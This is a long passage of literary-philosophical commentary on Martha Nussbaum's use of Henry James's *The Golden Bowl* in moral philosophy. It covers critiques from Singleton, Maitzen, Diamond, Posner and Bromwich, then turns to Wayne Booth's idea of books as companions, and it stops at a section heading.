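One belief Nussbaum argues against is that all valuable things can be measured on a single scale. She breaks it into the claims that every option in a choice contains some amount of one kind of value, that this kind of value is the same in every choice, and that actions matter only for their results. Anyone who accepts all of these claims will think that choosing well means getting as much of that value as possible, whether they call it pleasure or utility. Aristotle replied that honour, wisdom and pleasure are good in different ways. In the *Politics* he argues that the best flutes should go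 to the best players, and that anyone who wants height or good birth to count as well must believe that enough extra height could make up for being unable to play.

If Maggie's marriage and her father's company were different amounts of the same thing, choosing the larger amount would more than make up for losing the smaller. On Aristotle's view, nothing she gains with Amerigo replaces what she gives up in the scene on the bench. That seems right, but it proves less than Nussbaum sometimes suggests. A Utilitarian can rank one life above another without thinking that the better life has everything good in the worse one. The argument shows that Maggie has something to regret, but she might still have been able to compare the two lives.

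### The priority of the particular

Nussbaum also holds that particular judgements have priority over general rules, which she regards as summaries of good past judgements. If a rule conflicts with what a wise person sees in the case in front of her, the rule should normally give way.

One of Nussbaum's reasons for this is that new cases have features nobody foresaw. Aristotle compares ethics to medicine and navigation, where someone who knew only the textbook would be dangerous. He admires the builders of Lesbos, who measured curved stones with a strip of lead that bent to fit them. Another reason is that many features matter only in a certain context. A joke that suits one listener may hurt another. Ruth's coat was a sign of distress because the party was warm and she had said she was fine. In an unheated church, it would have meant nothing.

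The last reason concerns people who cannot be replaced. Aristotle objected to Plato's plan for raising children in common partly because he thought people care most for what is their own and for what is the only one they have. Maggie loves Adam himself, with whom she has a long history, and another man with the same fatherly qualities could not take his place.

A defender of rules can deal with some of this by adding exceptions. After the party, they can write down that coats matter in warm rooms, but that doesn't help a guest who needs to understand the coat during the party. Irreplaceable people are harder to account for, because even a complete list of Adam's qualities would leave out that he is Maggie's father. According to Singleton, Nussbaum still accepts that two people whose situations and histories matched in every detail ought, in many cases at least, to act in the same way. No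 other father and daughter will match the Ververs that closely, so readers can't copy what Maggie does. They can take from the scene what Nussbaum calls a direction of thought, which is to be as sensitive to their own father's character and history as Maggie is to Adam's.

### Feeling as part of seeing

Aristotle's wise person does the right thing and also feels the right emotions, towards the right people and to the right degree. Nussbaum adds that the feeling is often part of seeing the situation. If a man hears that his closest friend has died, repeats the news accurately and feels nothing, she would say he has not really taken it in.

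Her view depends on what she means by an emotion. In a passage that Singleton quotes, she describes emotions as responses that depend on beliefs about what has happened and how much it matters, not as blind surges. Fear changes when a person learns that the noise downstairs was the cat. Emotions can therefore be mistaken, much as beliefs can, and people can correct them. This partly answers the complaint that feelings distort judgement, as jealousy did for M, but it does not show that people always see better by feeling more. A surgeon may need to feel little during an operation, and the man who is numb on hearing of his friend's death may understand perfectly well and be in shock.

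### The Assinghams, and why rules still count

Nussbaum illustrates her account of rules with two minor characters. Fanny Assingham, who introduced Maggie to Amerigo, sits up late with her husband Bob, a retired colonel, discussing what has become of the two couples. Bob sorts people into familiar types, and they seldom surprise him. Fanny notices much more than he does, but she also invents a good deal. She enjoys the complications of her friends' lives so much that she can avoid asking what she owes them.

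Neither Fanny nor Bob judges well alone. Towards the end of the first volume, Fanny breaks down in tears and Bob comforts her. James has compared her struggle, which Bob has been watching, to paddling alone on a lake. He now imagines them sinking into the lake together, hand in hand, and says that afterwards they can talk better than before. Nussbaum thinks good judgement is roughly like this. Bob's blunt questions bring Fanny back to her obligations, and she helps him see what sort of case they are dealing with. Nussbaum describes perception as a loving conversation between rules and responses to particular cases. She also thinks people need rules while they are still learning, when they have no time to look closely, and when their own wishes are likely to mislead them.

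Nussbaum's other comparison is with improvisation: because Maggie has no ethics manual in which to look up what is salient, she must be like an actress who has to make up her part. An improvising actress has to listen more closely than one with a script, because she must follow what everybody else is doing. She can't simply do as she pleases, since she also has to remain faithful to what her character has already said and promised, and leave the others something they can continue from. Similarly, a jazz player must know the music and the other players well because there is no score to rely on.

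Maggie's answer that she sacrifices her father "to everything and to every one" meets this standard. She has about thirty seconds to find an answer that is consistent with months of pretending, reveals nothing about Amerigo, and leaves her father free to make his offer. She could not have derived it from a rule about honesty or the duties of daughters, although her commitments to both men limit what she can say. But the comparison also shows how improvisers can go wrong. Two people who know each other well may invent something graceful but unfair to someone who is not there, as the Ververs do when they decide where Charlotte will live.

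### Closing one's eyes

In "Flawed Crystals", her 1980 paper on the novel, Nussbaum follows Maggie's education from an earlier stage. Maggie begins by wanting to love people without hurting anyone. She has to learn that this is impossible, because she can't fully be a wife to Amerigo without leaving her father and taking her husband back from Charlotte.

Maggie also learns when to stop looking. Late in the novel, Charlotte is showing visitors round the gallery, and Maggie hears in her high voice something like "the shriek of a soul in pain". Maggie's father turns away with tears in his eyes. Amerigo, her husband, has shut himself up in darkened rooms. Maggie has been watching all of them for months, but now she kneels at her window and hides her face, even though she can tell Amerigo is near. Nussbaum calls this "a merciful closing of the eyes". If Maggie went on watching him, she would learn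 more about his humiliation and make it worse. Nussbaum says in her 2003 essay that love "requires us not to see too much", and she thinks readers who follow Maggie exercise mercy as well as astuteness.

Ordinary tact often works like this. If Ruth began to cry on the walk, her friend might look at the river until she had wiped her eyes. He has to notice her crying to do this, so he is perceptive in a way the guest who stayed at the party is not.

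It is harder to tell when looking away is merciful and when it is convenient. Amerigo benefits when Maggie stops watching him, but if she stops attending to Charlotte's pain, Charlotte gains nothing and Maggie gains a quieter conscience. Nussbaum acknowledges that, on her reading, Maggie's love for her husband requires her to be less than fair to Charlotte, and no amount of fine awareness would have let her do justice to them both. Murdoch's ideal of a gaze that is both just and loving leaves less room for such a conflict.

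### Charlotte and the problem of bias

Maggie's view of Charlotte is also the best test of whether the priority of the particular leaves any check on bias. On the bench Maggie says that one must always have "some imagination of the states of others". She means two acquaintances from America who envy her, but over the following weeks she imagines Charlotte's state in detail, following her in her mind from window to window. When she sees Adam and Charlotte walking round his collection, she pictures him holding a silken halter looped round his wife's neck and saying that he is leading Charlotte to her doom. Maggie feels her heart in her throat, and she almost tells Charlotte to hold on tight, because it will all come out somehow.

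Maggie notices with great delicacy, but she does nothing to stop what is happening, and the result suits her. On the bench she had felt that she and her father were "decent and competent together". If a perceptive person's view of the case overrides any general rule, and that person has an interest in the outcome, it is not obvious who or what could correct her.

Nussbaum replied in 2003 that people should not rely on perception alone. She says our loves are "infected" by racism and sexism, among other things, and we must be ready to criticise what we love. She turns to Kant, who thought that ordinary moral understanding is fairly good but easily led astray when our own interests are involved. An ethical theory states good principles in advance, which makes it harder for a man to persuade himself that asking for sexual favours at work is compatible with treating women as equals. It can also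 explain where bad habits of judgement come from, and lead someone who already cares about human dignity to consider what foreigners deserve. Even the strange vocabulary is useful, because having to describe her conduct in Kant's terms helps a person see it with more detachment. If Maggie had tried to state a principle that allowed two people to settle a third person's future without consulting her, she might have felt less decent and competent.

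This is a good reply, but it seems to conflict with some of what Nussbaum said about the particular, because if theory can overrule perception, then perception is not the final authority. One way to reconcile the two is to say that a principle gives Maggie a reason to look again. Her final judgement would still be a perception of this case, but it would have had to withstand an objection, as Fanny's theories have to withstand Bob's questions.

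That does not work for every example, however. Nobody should look more closely at a situation to decide whether asking for sexual favours is acceptable this time. Aristotle himself accepted some fixed prohibitions. He says that theft, murder and adultery, among other acts, are wrong in themselves, and that nobody can commit adultery well by choosing the right woman and the right moment. His prohibition on adultery applies to Amerigo. The priority of the particular is easier to defend if it applies only to the very many decisions that such prohibitions do not settle, including most of what Adam and Maggie decide on the bench.

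Theory is also a limited check. Nussbaum admits it does little for people who are "corrupt through and through", and a self-deceived person who is otherwise decent may think her own case is different. In this novel, the Ververs could check more directly by asking Charlotte, but neither does.

### Whether James belongs to Aristotle

Nussbaum calls James an ally whom Aristotle badly needs. Aristotle leaves most decisions to judgement in context and offers no worked examples of it, so readers have to look elsewhere to see whether his view is convincing. Singleton asks what James contributes, and whether a philosopher who believed in general principles could use that contribution equally well.

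Singleton first denies that Maggie is a model of good choice, citing her lie to Charlotte. Aristotle requires a virtuous act to come from a firm and settled character and to be chosen for its own sake. But Maggie is jealous of Charlotte for taking up her father's affection, and she lies partly to preserve a false harmony among the four of them. Singleton finds no compelling evidence that Aristotle would have called this a good choice.

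Nussbaum has a partial answer. She never offered Maggie's conduct as a recipe for saving a marriage, and a novel can use a heroine who sometimes fails to show how hard it is to see well. Maggie's flaws are part of the point of "Flawed Crystals". But Nussbaum does praise how father and daughter behave on the bench, and one cannot separate that scene from the lie. James says the two were helped through it because Adam had recently seen Maggie in Charlotte's embrace, and the embrace followed the lie. Nussbaum can still defend the quality of their attention, but she has to allow that it depends on a deception.

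Singleton's other, more damaging argument is that Kant needs perception too. His principles do not specify which cases they cover, and he saw that another rule could not settle this, since that rule would need a further rule for applying it, and so on without end. He asked, for example, whether a man who throws himself to certain death to save his country has murdered himself. He thought people have a duty to cultivate sympathy and should try to judge from the standpoint of everyone else. In his lectures he recommended books for refining the feelings. A Kantian could therefore benefit from reading *The Golden Bowl* and ask whether Maggie's lie denies Charlotte's humanity. Singleton concludes that James can help both philosophers but that neither depends on him.

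By 2003 Nussbaum had conceded much of this. She says Kant almost certainly did not share the mistaken view that the moral facts of a case are obvious. She also says Kantians and Utilitarians have reason to include novels in their inquiries, because they cannot judge the Aristotelian view fairly without them.

Kant and Aristotle still disagree about a person who does the right thing without the right feelings. Suppose that in the bench scene Adam had let his daughter go because he recognised a duty to do so, while feeling nothing in particular about her happiness. Kant allows that a person who is cold by temperament but still helps others can act with full moral worth. For Aristotle such a person falls short of virtue, and Nussbaum would add that this Adam had not completely understood what he was doing or for whom. Readers who share her reaction have some reason to prefer Aristotle. The Adam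 that James wrote acts well and feels the right things, so readers of the novel do not have to choose between the two philosophers.

### The case for *Middlemarch*

The literary critic Rohan Maitzen (2006), in *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch*, accepts Nussbaum's general idea that a novel's form can have ethical significance, but thinks Nussbaum chose the wrong novelist. Maitzen calls the consciousness Nussbaum wants readers to imitate "elitist, exclusionary, and morally inert".

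Maitzen takes Nussbaum's advice to be that one should see clearly, feel vividly and never close one's eyes. She calls it inert because ethics requires decisions, and she thinks somebody who followed it might never act. James keeps his readers inside the confusions of one mind at a time and gives them neither his own verdict nor enough information to reach theirs.

This is unfair to Maggie, who gets her way over nearly everything. It also leaves out the merciful closing of the eyes, which shows that Nussbaum does not think people should keep perceiving forever. The objection is stronger when applied to the reader, who can finish *The Golden Bowl* admiring its subtlety and still have no idea whether Charlotte deserved what happened to her. Nussbaum might reply that uncertainty is sometimes the honest result. Her 2003 essay suggests a better answer, since she wants people to read James alongside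 ethical theory, which can supply some of the questions he declines to ask.

The charge of elitism rests mainly on James's prose. Nussbaum says that we need texts we can read together and talk about as friends, but Maitzen finds that *The Golden Bowl* baffles many readers, and she suspects they conclude that James is their superior. Singleton adds that most people lack the leisure to examine their situations at such length. The Ververs have that leisure, and Adam tells Maggie on the bench that he has never meant her to work for her living.

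Nussbaum's best reply is that her claims also apply to other novelists, such as Dickens, whom she has written about. Noticing a coat doesn't require wealth or long sentences. But if perception is an ability for everyone, and she wants novels to play a large part in educating citizens, it matters that relatively few citizens will finish this novel.

Maitzen prefers *Middlemarch* because George Eliot keeps changing the point of view and explains why. Eliot describes a polished steel surface covered in random scratches, which seem to form circles around a candle held to it. She compares the candle to a person's egoism. Later she begins a chapter with Dorothea, the young heroine, breaks off to ask "but why always Dorothea?", and turns to Dorothea's dry, elderly husband, Casaubon. When Casaubon learns that he may soon die, Eliot first shows him from a distance as a black figure pacing a path.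 She then describes what "we" feel when a commonplace about death becomes real, followed by the thought "I must die". By the time she returns to him, Maitzen says, readers who disliked him have been through something like his fear, though they still know his faults.

Nussbaum could accept all of this without changing her theory, since Eliot's readers are also learning to respond with thought and feeling to a particular man. She would find it harder to defend using *The Golden Bowl* as her chief example. Eliot would probably have given Charlotte a chapter. In his second volume, James lets Maggie look "with Charlotte's grave eyes", but Maggie is still the one looking, and she has good reasons for not wanting to see too much.

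## Why Nussbaum says it takes a novel

Maitzen and Nussbaum disagree about which novelist to read, but someone might ask why it has to be a novelist. Aristotle said in one sentence that discernment rests with perception, and McDowell explained what that could mean in a few lines about a party. A philosopher could add more such examples, in more detail, and still write much less than the five hundred pages of *The Golden Bowl*, but Nussbaum thinks this would leave out part of the view. The third premise of the argument for novels, that some of them exercise perception by their form, depends largely on whether she is right.

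### Style as part of the content

In *Love's Knowledge* Nussbaum writes that literary form is "itself, a part of content", meaning that every way of writing about how to live suggests some opinion on the subject, whether or not the writer intends it. For example, if a philosopher argues in numbered propositions that life is too complicated for numbered propositions, the form of the argument suggests the opposite. In a 1983 passage reproduced in The Floating Library's blog post *Refusing to make any simplifying theoretical statements*, Nussbaum credits this point to the American philosopher Cora Diamond and writes that a text can easily imply by its style "that complexity is reducible, even if its content denies this".

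One of Nussbaum's examples is James's *The Ambassadors*. Lambert Strether has come to Europe to bring home the son of his fiancée, Mrs Newsome, but finds that her principles do not fit what he sees there. He tries to take in each new situation as it comes. He speaks "slowly and sociably, with full pauses and straight dashes", and Singleton quotes Nussbaum's remark that Strether's sentences are as awkward and risky as the life he describes. Mrs Newsome's sentences are crisp, and even her dress suits her opinions. Nussbaum regards her as a comic but respectful portrait of Kantian morality. She treats people as free wills and takes little interest in them as individuals.

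Nussbaum concludes that a Kantian character can appear in a novel but could not have told it, because the result would not have been a novel. This goes too far, since Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* is certainly a novel, and its narrator is a butler with very firm principles about dignity who tells the whole story in immaculate sentences. Nussbaum could reply that readers learn to see past the butler's view of things, so the book as a whole still favours perception over principle. That is a better claim, but it depends much more on what readers can work out about the narrator than on whether his sentences are crisp.

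### What a paraphrase loses

The claim about form is easiest to check on a short passage, such as the moment in the gallery when Adam turns away from the sound of Charlotte's voice. James writes that "the shame, the pity, the better knowledge, the smothered protest, the divined anguish even" overcame him. A fair summary might be that Adam was ashamed and sorry for his wife, knew more than he had admitted, wanted to object but did not, and guessed how much she was suffering.

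The summary attributes every feeling to Adam, but James does not. He writes "the shame" rather than "his shame", and since father and daughter have just exchanged a look across the gallery, and Maggie believes that he feels what she feels, the shame may belong to them both. The protest may be one Adam would like to make, or Charlotte's, smothered under her talk about the collection. James also leaves open what the "better knowledge" is better than. Perhaps it is better than the story all four of them have agreed to live by, in which case Adam has known for some time that it is only a story. The summary also has no equivalent of the word "even", which suggests that Adam could have put up with the shame and the pity but had hoped not to know about the anguish.

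Anyone who can list what the summary left out can write a longer one that includes it. The longer summary could say that the shame has no clear owner, and go on to give every suggestion in James's phrase its own sentence. Nussbaum would be right that reading it is different from reading James, whose readers have to wonder whose shame it is instead of being told that the question is open. The longer summary would also look complete, whereas no reader of James can be sure of having found everything in the phrase. But neither difference amounts to a truth that only James can state.

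Nussbaum seems to have moderated her position. In *Love's Knowledge* she rejects the more modest view that stories are just an efficient way to communicate what a theorist could also state. Singleton points out that by 1998 she says people need James to investigate Aristotle's view fairly, assess it and find it convincing. That could be true even if Aristotle had stated his view completely. She also allows that people can probably study Kantian and Utilitarian ethics well in abstract texts. The modest view is enough for the third premise, which is about what happens to readers.

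### What the reader does

Nussbaum's second claim is about the work readers do. In her 2003 essay, she says that a novel by James "does not simply represent ethical deliberation, it incites it". In the gallery, Maggie has to work out from one look what her father feels about his wife, and the reader has to work it out too, from only a few ambiguous nouns. Nussbaum adds that this effort has moral value in itself only if Aristotle was roughly right about what moral activity is. She concedes that a committed Utilitarian may find nothing in James but misunderstanding. Such a person could approve of puzzling over Adam Verver's blush if it led people to treat one another better, but would see no value in the puzzling itself.

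People also get this kind of practice in ordinary life, but Singleton lists the advantages that Nussbaum claims for novels. They take readers into situations they would never meet, and describe them more sharply than most people notice their own. They also give friends a shared experience to discuss. And because the story is not the reader's own, the reader is free of what Nussbaum calls the "vulgar heat" of personal jealousies and angers. Murdoch's M had to look at her daughter-in-law through her own jealousy, whereas a reader can examine Maggie's jealousy of Charlotte with nothing to lose, whichever woman deserves more sympathy.

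Singleton replies that readers depend on one author, who has decided what happened, what to leave out and how to describe the rest. In life, people can give rival accounts of the same events. Readers can't ask Charlotte what was wrong, but Ruth's friend could ask Ruth, and she might tell him that he had misunderstood everything.

Readers with no stake in a story can still be unfair about it. Nussbaum admits that readers are usually drawn to characters like themselves and can easily neglect the others. A woman whose husband once left her for a friend will not begin *The Golden Bowl* as a neutral judge. Even readers with no such history see most of the second volume through Maggie's eyes and are likely to want her to win. They are free of Maggie's own temptations, which helps, but they may be tempted to take her side.

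Nussbaum sensibly makes these claims only for some novels, chiefly James's late ones. If form is part of content, that must also be true of a thriller whose author gives each villain a scar and a foreign accent. Someone who reads many such books gets practice in judging people at a glance.

### Diamond and the case against theory

Diamond, whose approach to philosophy comes from Wittgenstein, thinks as highly of novels as Nussbaum does but is much more suspicious of ethical theory. They agree about one fault in recent moral philosophy, which Diamond describes in "Missing the Adventure", a reply to Nussbaum. She complains that philosophers such as William Frankena assume the facts of a moral case are plain and only the choice is hard. Such a philosopher would start Ruth's case with a friend who needs comfort, ask whether comforting her is worth missing the party, and leave out the guest who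 never noticed that anything was wrong.

Plenty of people are obtuse in everyday life and do not realise how hard it is to see what is going on around them. Diamond thinks these philosophers are worse, because they leave seeing and describing out of their account of moral thinking and so cannot distinguish an obtuse person from a perceptive one. She calls this "obtuseness on principle". Nussbaum accepts the point but thinks Diamond has picked weak opponents and forgotten how much broader most of the great moral philosophers were, from Plato to John Rawls.

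Diamond also objects to the way philosophers demand arguments. Onora O'Neill, a Kantian, had criticised Stephen Clark's book *The Moral Status of Animals* for appealing to our kinship with animals without arguing properly from it. Diamond answered that anyone who demands such an argument has already taken a side, because on some views people become better through what they love and attend to, and a novelist such as Dickens can change what they love and attend to without offering an argument. Nussbaum agrees that philosophers must take such views seriously, but she says Clark "is neither Dickens nor Henry James". He writes as an academic philosopher, and when she reads him she too wants to know where his arguments are.

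Nussbaum finds no outright argument in Diamond that theory is worthless, so she constructs one on Diamond's behalf. The argument is that if novels already train perception, works of ethical theory may be drab attempts at the same thing. Nussbaum replies that people who gave up philosophical theory would keep the half-baked theories they had picked up from popular economics, astrology and sexist custom. She thinks one can enjoy Dickens thoroughly without noticing what he says against such ideas. Readers who know James but no theory may come away with a vague impression that public life lacks something. A theorist can tell them that the trouble is measuring every good on one scale, and can argue the point with people who have never read James. Nussbaum doubts that an elegant reading of *The Golden Bowl* would "go down well at the World Bank" by itself.

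She also thinks readers need theory to find out whether James is right. His picture of the moral life is controversial, and someone who read only James would never learn what Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, could say against it.

Her most serious reason is that people love bad books too. She believes that for every reader who learns from Faulkner or Dickens to embrace mentally disabled people, dozens take crude stereotypes of them from other fiction. "Dozens" is a guess, but the worry does not depend on the number. Diamond could answer that the cure for a bad novel is a better one, but a reader who has just enjoyed the stereotypes is badly placed to judge which novel is better by taste alone. Nussbaum therefore wants readers to bring some principles to a book, even rough ones, and to test those principles against the book as well. She seems right, provided that a book does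 sometimes lead her to change a principle.

### Posner on *The Golden Bowl*

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a leader in the economic analysis of law, thought ethical criticism was a mistake. Posner (1997), in *Against Ethical Criticism*, compares a novel's moral content to a sculptor's clay, whose value as a building material has nothing to do with the value of the finished sculpture. Nussbaum replied the next year in "Exactly and Responsibly", and Booth also defended ethical criticism. Danilovich (2024), in *The Ethical (Re)Turn*, treats the exchange as a turning point in the return of ethical questions to literary studies.

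Posner doubts that understanding people makes anyone good, or that cultured people behave better than others. He also questions Nussbaum's claim that in the war against moral obtuseness the artist is "frequently our guide", asking what guidance James gives in *The Golden Bowl*. One reader may side with the lovers and think it unjust that Charlotte loses because she is poor and Maggie is rich. Another may despise Amerigo as a gold-digger and think Maggie spineless for keeping him. The closeness of father and daughter makes some readers uncomfortable, and one critic takes the novel to be a grim parody of marriage under capitalism. James doesn't press readers to choose among these interpretations. Posner suspects that James was not a moralist at all but "something a good deal stranger".

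Posner also noticed that Nussbaum's view of the Ververs had shifted. In a 1995 article on treating people as objects, she criticised Maggie and Adam for treating their spouses "as fine antique furniture". A person can attend beautifully to her father and still regard her husband as a possession, but Nussbaum's essay on the conversation between father and daughter gave readers little reason to suspect this.

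Singleton notes that Nussbaum, answering Posner, denied offering Maggie's conduct as a recipe for a marriage. This is a good reply to anyone looking for a moral. It also fits her account of reading, since readers would have nothing to deliberate about if the novelist settled every question.

Posner's list is also less damaging than it looks, because several of his readings are compatible. Amerigo may have married for money, Maggie may be insufferable, and Charlotte may still be in agony in the gallery. Someone who thought Charlotte was enjoying the tour would have misread the scene. Readers can therefore be right or wrong about what the characters feel, and they can practise getting it right. James gives them no comparable way to check their judgments about who wronged whom and how badly, so "guide" seems the wrong word for him.

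### *Poetic Justice* and sympathy for the excluded

Feijóo (2023), in *Una defensa débil del proyecto filosófico-literario de Martha Nussbaum*, divides Nussbaum's work on literature into two phases. In her essays of the 1980s, she asked what novels could add to moral philosophy and focused on how individuals deliberate. In 1994 she taught law and literature at the University of Chicago's law school, and in 1995 she published *Poetic Justice*, where she recommends certain novels to citizens, judges and officials. By then she cared less about how finely a daughter perceives her father than about whether people can feel compassion for those their society keeps at a distance.

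Nussbaum argues against economists and policy-makers who treat people as quantities to add up. She answers them with Dickens's *Hard Times*, in which Mr Gradgrind brings up his children on facts and forbids them to use their imagination. She also discusses E. M. Forster's *Maurice*, about a homosexual man in Edwardian England, and Richard Wright's *Native Son*, about Bigger Thomas, a young black man from the Chicago slums who kills two women.

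Nussbaum wants readers to imagine such a life from the inside, then step back and judge from their own position what the suffering means and what follows for real people in similar circumstances. The second step draws on Adam Smith, who thought people could judge their own conduct by imagining how a sympathetic but impartial spectator would see it. Readers are in much the same position as that spectator, because they care about the characters but have nothing to gain from them. This lack of a personal stake, which also helped readers see Maggie without jealousy, makes them a model for judges, who ought to be in a similar position. David Bromwich, who reviewed *Poetic Justice* in the London Review of Books, thinks Smith is an odd ally for Nussbaum, because his spectator relied on what educated Scots in 1759 already considered proper, whereas she wants sympathy to reach people whom convention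 leaves out.

Form still matters in *Poetic Justice*, although Dickens's form is very different from James's. *Hard Times* is full of jokes, rhythm and far-fetched comparisons, and anyone who enjoys them is already doing something Gradgrind would forbid. Nussbaum thinks this play of fancy can make people see others more generously. She once asked a law student, Mr Riley, what he used to think about when he sang "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". He described a sky blazing with stars and bands of colour, which had somehow led him to see his cocker spaniel in a new way, and then to think differently about his parents and other children. Bromwich remarks that it "could have led to almost anything".

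Bromwich has a more serious objection to Nussbaum's treatment of *Native Son*. She expects readers to see how far other people created the circumstances that shaped Bigger, and so to incline towards mercy. Bigger's lawyer pleads for him in much the same way. But Wright also says that Bigger had "created a new life for himself" by murdering, and he keeps Bigger's sense of himself separate from the excuses that other people make for him.

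A reader who comes to see Bigger as a victim of racism has learned something true and necessary for understanding him. But this perception is coarse by the standard Nussbaum applied to Maggie and Adam, because it would fit thousands of other young men who killed no one. A good reader of *Native Son* needs sympathy for an excluded group, which requires noticing what its members have in common, as well as fine perception of what is peculiar to Bigger. Nussbaum's interest in citizenship inclines her towards what he shares with others.

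### Novels that already agreed with her

Posner complains that Nussbaum "preselected" the three novels because their authors share her opinions on the social questions the books raise. If she thought literature was a source of moral insight, he says, she would compare books that take different moral positions. He would pair *Hard Times* with *The Rise of Silas Lapham*, William Dean Howells's novel about a businessman with a conscience, and *Native Son* with *Prester John*, John Buchan's imperial adventure about an African rising. He also asks why she did not choose *Othello*, a much greater work about a black man who kills a white woman. He answers that the play contains too many of the prejudices of its time to be safe for her purpose.

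Nussbaum more or less admits the charge of selection but denies that it does harm. In the passages from "Exactly and Responsibly" that Feijóo quotes, she claims only that certain specific works develop compassion in a way useful to citizens, and she adds that even these need a close connection with the arguments of ethical theory. Posner cannot refute that claim by naming novels full of cruelty and contempt. Feijóo also thinks that Posner has misunderstood what Nussbaum needs to defend. Nussbaum needs to show only that moral questions are part of what some novels are about, not that sound morals make a novel better as literature.

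This reply is fair, but it is inconsistent with Nussbaum's bolder claim in *Poetic Justice*, quoted in the London Review of Books, that the genre itself "generally constructs empathy and compassion in ways highly relevant to citizenship". Posner lists great novelists, including James, who take for granted an upper class living off the labour of people they barely mention. Nussbaum cannot defend the genre in general by saying that she chose her examples carefully.

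The reply also limits what her three novels can be evidence for. Medical students learn to spot fractures by studying X-rays chosen because the fracture is clear, but nobody would use those X-rays to find out how common fractures are. Similarly, *Hard Times* may help a judge notice what a cost-benefit analysis has left out, if there is independent reason to think something is missing. Nussbaum has to argue for that reason against Posner, who says that no economist today makes Gradgrind's mistake.

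Nussbaum ought to welcome Posner's reading list by her own method. She says people should test their convictions against the best rival views, which is why she sends admirers of James to read Bentham. Students who read *Native Son* alongside *Prester John* would have to judge for themselves which author had seen his characters more accurately, and find the details that supported their judgment. They would get more practice in perception than from three novels whose authors agreed with their teacher. But some might prefer Buchan, and in *Poetic Justice* Nussbaum wants readers to come away with compassion.

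## Booth: books as companions

Nussbaum chose novels that she expected to make readers more compassionate towards people their society excludes. Wayne Booth's book on the ethics of fiction began with one such reader, Paul Moses, who found the compassion in *Huckleberry Finn* insulting. Moses was the only Black member of the humanities staff at the University of Chicago. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Breaking With the Merely Great*, he announced in a staff room in 1963 that he would no longer teach the novel, in which a white boy travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, an escaped slave. Moses objected to much more than the racial slur that Twain's characters use. He disliked the book's assumptions about how freed slaves would behave towards white people, and he thought Twain's cleverness made those assumptions more harmful.

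Booth and the rest of Moses's colleagues were shocked. In passages quoted in a University of Waterloo guide to his work, Booth recalls thinking that Moses had violated "academic norms of objectivity" and that a shoddy education had left him unable to recognise a classic. Twenty-five years later, Booth described *The Company We Keep* as an effort to discover why that response "will not do". He had come to think that Moses was practising a legitimate kind of literary criticism when he asked what the novel did to him and his students.

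### The implied author

Booth's account of reading depends on the implied author, a term he had introduced in *The Rhetoric of Fiction*. Huck narrates *Huckleberry Finn* and believes that helping a slave escape is a sin, but readers soon realise that somebody wiser has arranged the story so that they will disagree with him. That wiser person is the implied author, who is not quite Samuel Clemens, the man who wrote as Mark Twain, because Clemens had many moods and opinions that never got into the book. Readers know the implied author only through the choices they find in the text, such as which jokes to make and whom to make them about.

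In "Why Ethical Criticism Can Never Be Simple", Booth retells his favourite illustration, a conversation with Saul Bellow in the early 1960s. Bellow said he was spending four hours a day revising *Herzog*, which was still too long, and that he was cutting out the parts of himself he didn't like. Booth thinks Bellow was making a new and probably better self as he revised. Someone who reads *Herzog* for ten hours spends that time with the new self, and might have liked the Bellow of the early drafts much less.

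This is why Booth objects to critics who declare the author dead. If nobody made the choices in a novel, a reader has no one to trust or distrust, and Booth thinks readers have a right and even a duty to ask whether an author's choices were good. But readers have to infer the implied author, and they can infer different people from the same pages. Booth admits that we have "in a sense created" the friendships we then judge.

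### Three kinds of friend

Aristotle distinguished friends who are useful to each other, friends who enjoy each other's company, and friends who love each other for their good character. The first two kinds tend to end when the usefulness or the enjoyment does. Friends of the third kind also help and enjoy each other, but they spend time together mainly because the life they share is worth living for its own sake.

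Booth applies this to books. A traveller keeps a phrase book because it is useful and perhaps a detective story for pleasure. Booth thinks that readers of the best books come to share the implied author's aspirations and loves for a while. He suggests asking the implied author, as one might ask a new acquaintance, "Do you, my would-be friend, wish me well?" The alternative is that only the author will profit.

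Booth contrasts Norman Mailer's *The Executioner's Song* with Anne Tyler's *Dinner at the Homesick Restaurant*. Mailer writes about violence in America, but he mixes fact and fiction so casually that Booth never trusts him. Tyler writes about one family, and Booth feels that she is "giving me everything she's got" and that she cares what will become of him as he reads. He claims only that Tyler treats her reader better, not that she is the kinder person in life.

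Booth also offers seven scales for comparing the company that books provide, including how intimate or reserved a book is, how tightly it holds together, and whether it ranges widely or concentrates on a little. A hostile reviewer, in a notice also titled *The Company We Keep*, complains that Booth's ideal normally lies somewhere in the middle and that his conclusions are often banal. The scales are more useful for describing a book than for ranking it, since a good friend may or may not be reserved. Booth also considers how foreign a book's world is to its reader, but he cares more about how much the book teaches readers about dealing with the unfamiliar, and he does not think the most foreign book is best.

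None of this requires an author to preach, or even to be respectable. Booth, as quoted by Danilovich, counts "powers" and "strengths" as virtues, so wit and energy qualify. He says some friends do us a great deal of good even though they are clearly immoral by many standards. The message of Yeats's poem "The Fiddler of Dooney" is that art is the highest calling, which Booth finds quite trivial. But the poem is beautiful, and he thinks reading more Yeats would be one of the best things he could do for himself.

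### What a plot makes a reader want

Booth asks first who readers are while they read, whereas moralists usually ask whether a novel will make them behave better afterwards. He answers mostly by looking at what readers want. He says of a story's strongest effect on him, "I am made to want something that I do not yet have enough of". Someone absorbed in *Huckleberry Finn* wants Jim to get away, and is dismayed when Jim and Huck drift past the turning for the free states in a fog. A white reader in 1885 who had never given much thought to Black people's freedom might have spent several evenings hoping that Jim would go free.

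Booth argues that readers really have these wishes and aren't only pretending to. In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* he had distinguished two things that readers do at once. They pretend that Huck and Jim exist, and may weep tears that they know to be in some way false. They also join the audience Twain was writing for, and they do this "really and not just in pretence". They are really amused by Huck's jokes, and they really hope that the story will turn out a certain way. Booth concludes that readers cannot desire bloodshed in a story without desiring it themselves.

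Someone who enjoys murder mysteries may hope for a second body by chapter ten without wanting any real person to die. This reader wants to spend an evening being entertained by fictional deaths. Booth would ask whether that is a good way to spend an evening, but it is a much milder desire than a desire for real bloodshed.

Booth also thinks people build their characters partly by faking them. A man who imitates a patient friend may eventually become more patient, and a reader who goes along with a generous author tries out being generous. Readers can then compare the desires they tried out with the ones they already wanted to have. Someone might finish Tyler's novel wishing she cared as much about her own brothers as she had about the ones in the book. Booth calls this a desire for better desires. He believes stories also affect what people do afterwards, though his view of reading does not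 depend on it.

### Changing his mind about *Huckleberry Finn*

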